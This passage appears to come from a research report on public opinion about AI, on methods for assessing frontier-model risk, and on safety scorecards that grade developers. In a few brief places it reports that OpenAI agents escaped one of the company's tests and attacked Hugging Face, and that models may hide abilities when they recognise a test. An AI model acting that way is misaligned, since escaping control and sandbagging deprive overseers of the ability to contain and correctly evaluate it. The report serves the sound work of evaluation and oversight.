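The last two polls make the best comparison because Ipsos conducted both within a few weeks. The share with a negative view of AI was 18 points higher in the ABC poll than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the share who called AI good was 31 points higher, which growing alarm can't explain. About half of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side. The results suggest that many people with mixed feelings leaned towards "good". A newspaper could therefore report truthfully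 that only one American in nine sees AI as positive, or that more than four in ten do.

### Support for slowing down

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

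The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked directly about slowing AI development, which people may not want even if they think it is moving too fast. Of the respondents, 55% thought slowing it would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the CBS survey, very few respondents thought AI development should stop completely.

The polls don't settle whether Americans would accept a slowdown if it helped China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. In the same week, most respondents in the CBS survey said that the country must develop AI faster than China. These results are compatible because CBS's respondents could endorse competition without giving up safety. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose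 between the two, but few people would want to vote against "safely and responsibly". A harder question would specify the tradeoff, for example by asking whether respondents would still support a one-year delay if Chinese companies took the lead.

In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This is consistent with the ranking in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

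People are less sure who should impose the safeguards. Of the young adults in the CNBC poll, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation. In the Veleonis poll, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job with AI. An outside body could appeal to people who distrust both companies and politicians. But writing rules is a different job from testing models, so these answers are only indirect evidence of support for the outside evaluators Amodei has proposed.

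### Did opinion move after the summer of 2026?

The best baseline is Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), because Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has barely changed since. It was 52% again in late June 2026, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

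Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society before and after the September warnings. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between them about 4 points (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so the rise could be chance. The comparison also can't show the effect of the July attack, because the August poll came after it.

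YouGov found a bigger change in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The risks of AI were called very serious by 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This partisan gap matters for interpreting any rise because President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI development, and some respondents may have been answering partly about him.

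Comparing different pollsters' questions about the pace of AI doesn't settle whether concern has grown. In a January Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 59% said AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 63% in a February Pew poll, 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll reported by YouGov (2026), and 64% in a September AP-NORC poll. Concern seems to rise and then fall back, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and the answers in the YouGov and AP-NORC polls leave almost no room for that response. If Pew's unsure respondents had divided like everyone else, its figure would have been 75% (63 ÷ 84), and the polls would show concern falling since February. On this evidence, most Americans were already uneasy before the summer, and any later increase was probably modest.

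### Outside the United States

All these polls cover only Americans. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. An executive's warning may therefore reach a less worried audience abroad. But because the comparison is about AI in daily life, it doesn't show whether people elsewhere trust Altman or Amodei more than Americans do.

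### Who is believed?

None of these polls tests whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an executive, a scientist or a former employee. An experiment could test this by showing randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI risk, attributed to a different speaker in each group, and then asking everyone how likely the danger is. A second set of groups would read a reassurance instead. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms can't answer this question either, because they varied the subject of the headlines, not the speaker.

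Trust ratings are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because someone who distrusts Amodei in general may still believe a warning that seems to go against his own interests.

After the executives' September warnings, a majority of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good, but many of them probably thought so already. In February, seven months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Reuters/Ipsos result therefore doesn't show that the warnings changed public opinion.

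## What makes a developer's risk assessment adequate?

Most people can't check a company's assurance themselves, so they have to trust the risk assessment behind it. If the company publishes enough documents, an outsider can use them to judge whether the evidence in that assessment supports its conclusion.

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long assessed risk in roughly the same order. They identify what could go wrong, model how it would cause harm, measure the hazard, test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, compare it with a limit and decide whether to go ahead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this process to AI in four components: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit, reducing them, and governing the whole process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,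 2026) points out that most existing AI standards predate frontier models and cover narrower systems, so developers can't simply adopt one.

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person carry out a biological attack. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers increasingly agree that help for non-experts is the right place to set a threshold. The company's numbers below are invented.

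### Finding the dangers and tracing how they cause harm

A sound assessment starts from the dangers researchers have already described. Campos and colleagues would let a company exclude a danger only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the company would have to record its reasons. The company should then look for unlisted dangers through open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore the model without a fixed set of harms in mind. For example, an early assessment that considered only the biology a model learned in training would need revising once models could read very long documents, because users could then supply the missing knowledge themselves.

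In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) turned the Campos framework into 65 criteria and applied them to 12 companies' safety frameworks. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks. The study judged written commitments, and some companies may do more than they promise. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models, which is hard to do when a model's abilities depend on the prompts and tools a user gives it.

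The next step is a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into stages. Nuclear engineers do this in both directions, using event trees to follow a fault to its possible consequences and fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes. Suppose one person a year seriously attempts a biological attack, with a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of then producing the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The yearly risk of a successful attack is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If the AI model raises the chance of producing the agent to 15%, the yearly risk triples to 1.5%. The company now knows that help with production matters a great deal, and that it may learn very little from testing whether the AI model can recite facts about diseases.

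An adequate risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is, not only whether it is possible. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They note that this can make a company too strict, because other obstacles may stop an attacker. Without an estimate of likelihood, a company also can't say how much risk a release would add.

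### Measuring what the model can do

A company can test its model on a set of questions, called a benchmark, or measure uplift by having people attempt a task with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and software already available. A sound uplift study randomly assigns people to use either the model or only those other resources.

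That paper's review found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that outsiders couldn't compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on experts' qualitative judgements without control groups or statistical thresholds set in advance. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 did describe a controlled trial of the model's help with acquiring bioweapons. However, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that outsiders can't examine that trial's methods, which makes it less useful to them.

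Small studies can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 2 of 30 people complete a laboratory task using the internet, and 4 of another 30 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled. But if the model made no difference and six of the 60 would have succeeded anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two-thirds of the time. The developer therefore can't conclude from this study either that the model helps or that it is harmless.

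*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was too small to produce statistically significant results. It was still informative because it tested laboratory work, while earlier studies had mostly tested whether AI helped people plan an attack or write a protocol. Those earlier studies could overstate the danger, since someone with excellent instructions may still fail in the lab.

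The results of a risk assessment also depend on which users it tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies' thresholds often don't specify whether they concern a novice or an expert attacker. A company that tests only novices may underestimate what an expert could do with the same model.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, also matters. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers used poor prompts, or because its safeguards made it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reports don't always let readers tell these explanations apart. If a company tests only the version with safeguards, it learns little about what would happen if someone bypassed them.

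McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so that readers could see such details. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of results. A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partially satisfies and 0 for the rest. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a baseline that appears only in another paper.

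One criterion is that an assessment should state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the testers decided this beforehand. In STREAM's example, a company states in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score would only call for further testing. The test is easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

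STREAM lets companies give dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them. That body then confirms what it has seen. The checklist deliberately measures only the quality of reporting. A company could get a perfect score by describing a bad test thoroughly, and McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the score to decide whether a model is safe.

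The 2025 checklist is labeled version 1, with an update planned. Its criteria don't fully cover uplift studies, and it gives only preliminary guidance on them. The threshold exceedance framework, published in July 2026, fills part of that gap with criteria for who should take part in these studies and what counts as material uplift.

### Thirty failures out of thirty

Suppose the company has its model attempt one dangerous task without human help in 30 independent trials, and the model fails every time. These failures don't prove that the model can't do the task, though the company may be tempted to report that it can't.

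If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, this is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At a success rate of 10%, the chance falls to about 4%. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which the chance is 5%, which here is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving 10%. By the same rule, the company would need about 300 straight failures to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

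This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the company ran ten different versions of the task three times each, and the three runs always had the same result, it effectively has only ten independent observations. The upper bound is then about 26%.

The bound also applies only to the model as the company tested it. Suppose a second team gives the same model better instructions, more time and a tool for running code, and the model then succeeds in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%. The first team's result was accurate for its weaker set-up, but even 3,000 trials with that set-up wouldn't have shown what the model could do with the better one.

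Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20).

An honest conclusion might read: "In 30 independent trials, with safeguards switched off and the tools listed here, the model never completed the task. Under these conditions, its true success rate could be as high as about 10%. Our testers spent two weeks trying to improve its performance, and a better-equipped team might get further. We have not shown that the model lacks this ability, so we are applying the safeguards we would require for a model that has it."

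A rate of up to 10% might be acceptable for some tasks, depending on how much the task contributes to the risk model. The company should have decided before the test what result would reassure it.

### Testing the safeguards and estimating the remaining risk

Campos and colleagues link capabilities to safeguards through two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a task. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of dangerous requests they stop. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level.

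In the invented case, the model without safeguards would raise the yearly risk by one percentage point, from 0.5% to 1.5%. If the company's limit is an increase of 0.1 points, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of would-be attackers from getting useful help. If they stop only 80%, the model adds 0.2 points. If the model were half as dangerous, stopping 80% would be enough. Once the company has chosen a limit and measured the model's capability, it can calculate how strong the safeguards need to be.

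In a sound test, skilled people try to defeat the safeguards, with enough time and access to make a serious attempt. The test also covers protection against theft, since filters on the company's servers are useless once somebody has stolen the model. The company must repeat the tests after release, because attackers learn new methods.

Developers often list several safeguards and mistakenly assume that they fail independently. Two filters that each stop 90% of dangerous requests would together stop 99% if they did, but a single trick might defeat both. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them, which is a more basic weakness. For loss of control, companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

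To estimate the remaining risk, the company has to combine test results with judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. For instance, experts could judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points.

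The company should report such estimates as ranges. If experts think that someone using the unprotected model would have an 8% to 30% chance of producing the agent, safeguards that stop 80% of attackers leave a yearly risk of 0.56% to 1%, of which the model adds 0.06 to 0.5 percentage points. The company's limit of 0.1 points falls inside that range, so the company can't honestly claim to have met it, even though the estimate based on the most favourable assumption is below the limit.

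### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

A company that chooses its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that its model meets. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance helps prevent this kind of motivated reasoning. Regulators in other industries often set a numerical limit. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

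The British nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries require risks between two such limits to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means that operators must keep reducing them until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

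AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model gives novices significant help with a weapon. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because their frameworks used terms like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them measurably.

The main objection to numerical limits for AI is that nobody has the data to apply them. Engineers have decades of records of how often aircraft parts fail, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues accept that current estimates are highly unreliable, and add that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably.

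However, the aviation limit didn't come from counting crashes either. By the rule used for the 30 trials, testers would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to confirm the limit directly. Engineers instead rely on models that combine the failure rates of many parts, and AI developers could build similar models from the stages of an attack. This only partly answers the objection, because an engine part has a measurable failure rate, while the chance that a terrorist will try something new is a matter of judgement and can change as attackers learn what works.

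A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it gives a number. Publishing the number at least lets other people dispute it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks laboratories that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify their beliefs and show their reasoning.

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would set a limit on risk, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base most decisions on those capabilities because they are easier to test. Campos and colleagues would also accept a limit that describes the harm in words and gives it a probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Both groups think regulators should ultimately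 set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to absolute risk (the total) or to marginal risk (the amount a model adds to some baseline). Marginal risk is often the sensible measure, because withholding a model that only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine protects nobody. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Some industries use it too. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

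Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with a world that already contains the most dangerous models available, and finds that companies are inconsistent about which they mean. In the invented case, suppose rivals' models have already raised the yearly risk of an attack from 0.5% to 0.65%, and the new model would raise it to 0.7%.

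| Baseline | Risk before release | Risk after release | Added risk | Within the limit of 0.1 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points | No |
| Rivals' models already available | 0.65% | 0.7% | 0.05 points | Yes |

The evidence about the model is the same in both rows, but the verdicts differ. If society had instead set an absolute limit of 0.6%, the risk would already have been too high before the new model came out.

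By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that considered risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI said in its framework that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a similar provision, because the company reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

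Williams and colleagues explain how such reasoning can fail. A company would have to know what the rival's model can do and how good its safeguards are, and it may lack the information to judge either. For misuse, it would also have to assume that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both. Accidents depend more on how many people use a model, so a second badly protected chatbot puts more people at risk. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

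Comparing risk with rivals' can also let it rise without anyone breaking a limit. If ten releases each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk left by the one before, every company meets the 0.1-point limit, but the risk doubles from 0.5% to 1%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone.

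The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes a simpler objection. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, so if they share the risk equally, each is responsible for a tenth to a third of it. A company that thought the industry was creating a 10% chance of catastrophe would be responsible for at least 1%, which is still enormous. The division is crude because developers don't contribute equally, but it shows that a single developer's marginal contribution can be large.

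A good assessment therefore reports the total risk as well as the increase the model causes, and specifies the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum is right that companies should concentrate on dangers their models increase. But the assessment should compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. Otherwise, each new model will become part of the next baseline, and small increases will go unnoticed.

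### Making the decision

The final step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, improve its safeguards or stop. In a sound process, the earlier steps largely determine the choice. The invented company needs safeguards that stop 90% of attackers, but its safeguards stop 80%, so it shouldn't release the model until they improve.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks left room for discretion, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions like pausing, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Campos and colleagues propose giving each risk a named owner, having the board oversee senior managers' decisions, and employing auditors independent enough to challenge them.

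Time pressure can also undermine a decision. STREAM's criteria include how long the company had to interpret its results before release and whether anybody disagreed about what they meant. Results that arrive the evening before an already announced launch probably have little influence on it.

### Safety cases

A safety case presents the whole assessment as one argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, and industries from healthcare to car making have since adopted them. The standard definition is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The setting matters because a case for a chatbot that runs behind the company's filters wouldn't cover releasing the same model for anyone to download.

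The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments for frontier AI. The inability argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing, the control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, and the alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

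The invented company would probably begin with an inability argument, but 30 failures don't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%. It could then try a control argument, but that requires evidence that its safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and its tests show only 80%. An alignment argument wouldn't help, because the danger comes from a person misusing the model. The case fails, and a critic can see which claim lacks support. This is the main advantage over a system card that lists dozens of test results and then states that the risk is low.

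Alignment arguments are especially hard to support, because a model that recognises a test might hide its abilities or behave better than usual. Any safety case can also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that the developer should start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, which would let outsiders look for weaknesses the company had missed.

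### Grading the policy behind the assessment

An outsider may also want to judge whether a company's general policy is likely to produce good assessments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for this, with 21 more specific indicators.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Evidence for each causal step |
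| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty and error? | Safety margins |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Enough money, staff and time |
| Adherence | Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? | Staff incentives to comply |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their work? | Freedom from interference by product teams |
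| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clear wording |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Audits of how the company applies it |

Graders mark the framework from A to F on each criterion. It gets an A if it fully satisfies the criterion and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, a C if it meets the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F if it fails completely. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the grading could be done through surveys, Delphi studies or audits. Only auditors would see confidential information, so their grades would be the most useful for judging whether a company follows its own policy.

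Under the credibility criterion, a company gets no credit for following the industry's best practice if that practice is inadequate. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

They also admit that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six levels apart, and that the rubric weights every criterion equally. Equal weighting could make an average grade misleading. A company with clear documents, competent staff and frequent audits might do well on six criteria while its safeguards don't keep the risk acceptable.

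The rubric doesn't seem to have changed since 2024. The 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues later wrote are more specific, but they mostly record whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Neither tool can show whether a particular model's assessment is sound, because a company with an excellent policy can still announce, after only 30 trials, that its model lacks a capability.

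## How do independent scorecards grade developers, and how reliable are the grades?

Most people see a developer's letter grade or percentage in the news and never check its documents against a list of criteria. These grades usually come from one of two non-profits. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' general safety practices, and SaferAI, based in France, grades their written safety frameworks.

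### The AI Safety Index

The institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected company documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

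Each of the seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains closest to their own field. The indicators had no fixed weights, so a reviewer could treat one serious failing as decisive. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

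| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

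The Index's text and tables disagree on two grades. The text gives OpenAI an overall C+, but the tables show a C. The text also implies that the best Existential Safety grade was a C−, but the tables show a D+. The tables are more likely to be right about OpenAI, since a C+ is worth 2.3 points and the company scored 2.28.

The institute appears to round letter grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 points short of a B−, and xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D−. Headlines such as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) are accurate, but would have been wrong if two reviewers had each graded Anthropic one letter higher in a single domain.

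### What the reviewers found missing

The Risk Assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out on their current flagship models. The institute ranks OpenAI first, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. Two reviewers thought OpenAI had tested for the broadest range of dangers, and another praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. But the institute describes three gaps that affect almost every company.

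No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected. The controlled trial Anthropic reported for Claude 4 concerned an older model. Without such a trial, a company has to guess from benchmark scores how much its newest model would help an attacker.

Hardly any company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. Readers need to know the terms of outside testing, though payment alone doesn't discredit a test, since companies routinely pay their own auditors.

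Companies also reveal little about the risks of using new models internally. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad internal use. This disclosure exposed OpenAI to specific criticism that the other companies avoided by staying silent. The lack of disclosure looked more serious later in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests rather than from a customer product.

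The reviewers were harshest about Existential Safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Every company also got a D or an F in this domain in the previous edition, as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026, reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A D+ here therefore means that a company does some useful research but has no plan for controlling superintelligence that the reviewers found credible.

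One reviewer also objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a company that detects deception in a model can still delay its release, so the objection applies mainly to companies that have not said what they would do after finding a problem.

### How an average hides a weak domain

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to points as follows:

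| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The points add up to 15.3, and dividing by six gives 2.55. The published score of 2.66 is higher because the institute averages the unrounded scores.

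The B+ for information sharing offsets the D+ for existential safety, and together they average 2.3, a C+. Even if the reviewers had given Anthropic an F for existential safety, its overall average on these figures would have been 2.33, still a C+. An average is reasonable for judging a company's general conduct. It is misleading for judging whether the company could control a dangerous system, because publishing a chatbot's instructions doesn't make up for having no plan to control such a system. The separate grades for Existential Safety and Risk Assessment are more useful for that.

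Averaging also affects the order of the lower-ranked companies. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh. It got an F for Current Harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C−. Reviewers in that domain cited reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children. Across the other five domains, xAI's letter grades average 0.54, Alibaba Cloud's 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.34. Someone interested only in catastrophic risk therefore has little reason to rank xAI below the other two, although rounding could reverse these small differences.

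The order of the top three is more secure. OpenAI's letter grade is no higher than Anthropic's in any domain, and Google DeepMind's is no higher than OpenAI's, so changing the domain weights would make little difference.

### Grading the safety frameworks alone

The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues covers less, but in more detail. The researchers scored 12 developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, giving less credit for discretionary wording than for firm commitments. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions and weighted the criteria within each dimension by importance.

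Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, not the version it adopted in February 2026.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score, using the same weights, if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. This is evidence that better frameworks are practical, because at least one of the companies has already written each of the commitments needed to reach that score.

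A developer that copied the best practices of its peers would score 75% on governance, which includes having a senior risk officer and internal audits, but only 39% on analysing risk and setting limits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be invented.

These percentages measure how close a company's framework comes to a benchmark that SaferAI derived from aviation, nuclear power and finance, not how safe the company is. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework is far from that benchmark, which a critic could consider the wrong one. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped to write both the study and the risk management framework it uses as the benchmark. The researchers call the benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

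In July 2025, SaferAI published ratings based on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and no company's risk management was rated better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower than in SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024. Their lower scores may reflect a change in method more than any change at the companies, because the first ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, while the later ones drew only on its framework.

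### Do the scorecards rank companies alike?

Five companies appear in all three sets of grades.

| Company | Index, overall score | Index, Safety Frameworks | Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% | 18% |

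The rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework described concrete threat scenarios and committed the company to monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The Index also scores research and testing, where Google DeepMind is much stronger than Meta. Both rankings could be right, because a company can do good safety work while promising little.

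The agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. The two SaferAI columns come from the same organisation and are almost one measurement. The Index isn't fully independent of them, because the institute took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, so the overlap doesn't guarantee agreement, but an error in SaferAI's evidence could affect all three sets of grades.

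Scorecards differ much more in the absolute scores they give companies. An earlier one from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75%, even though the company had not yet published its policy on scaling up capabilities responsibly. That scorecard measured how well companies had answered a government request for information about their safety policies, which is an easier test than comparison with the nuclear industry. Percentages from different scorecards therefore can't be compared.

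The Index ranked the same three developers at the top, in the same order, in July 2025 and a year later. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64 points, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. This consistency is some evidence that the grades aren't arbitrary. But the institute keeps most of its indicators and reviewers from one edition to the next, and a new panel might grade differently.

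Over that year, Anthropic's safety framework grade in the Index rose from a C to a B−, even though the company had replaced its pause pledge with weaker language. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have thought that the new framework's greater detail and its provision for outside review of risk reports outweighed the weaker pledge. But the higher grade could mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how firmly Anthropic has bound itself.

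### Hidden disagreement among reviewers

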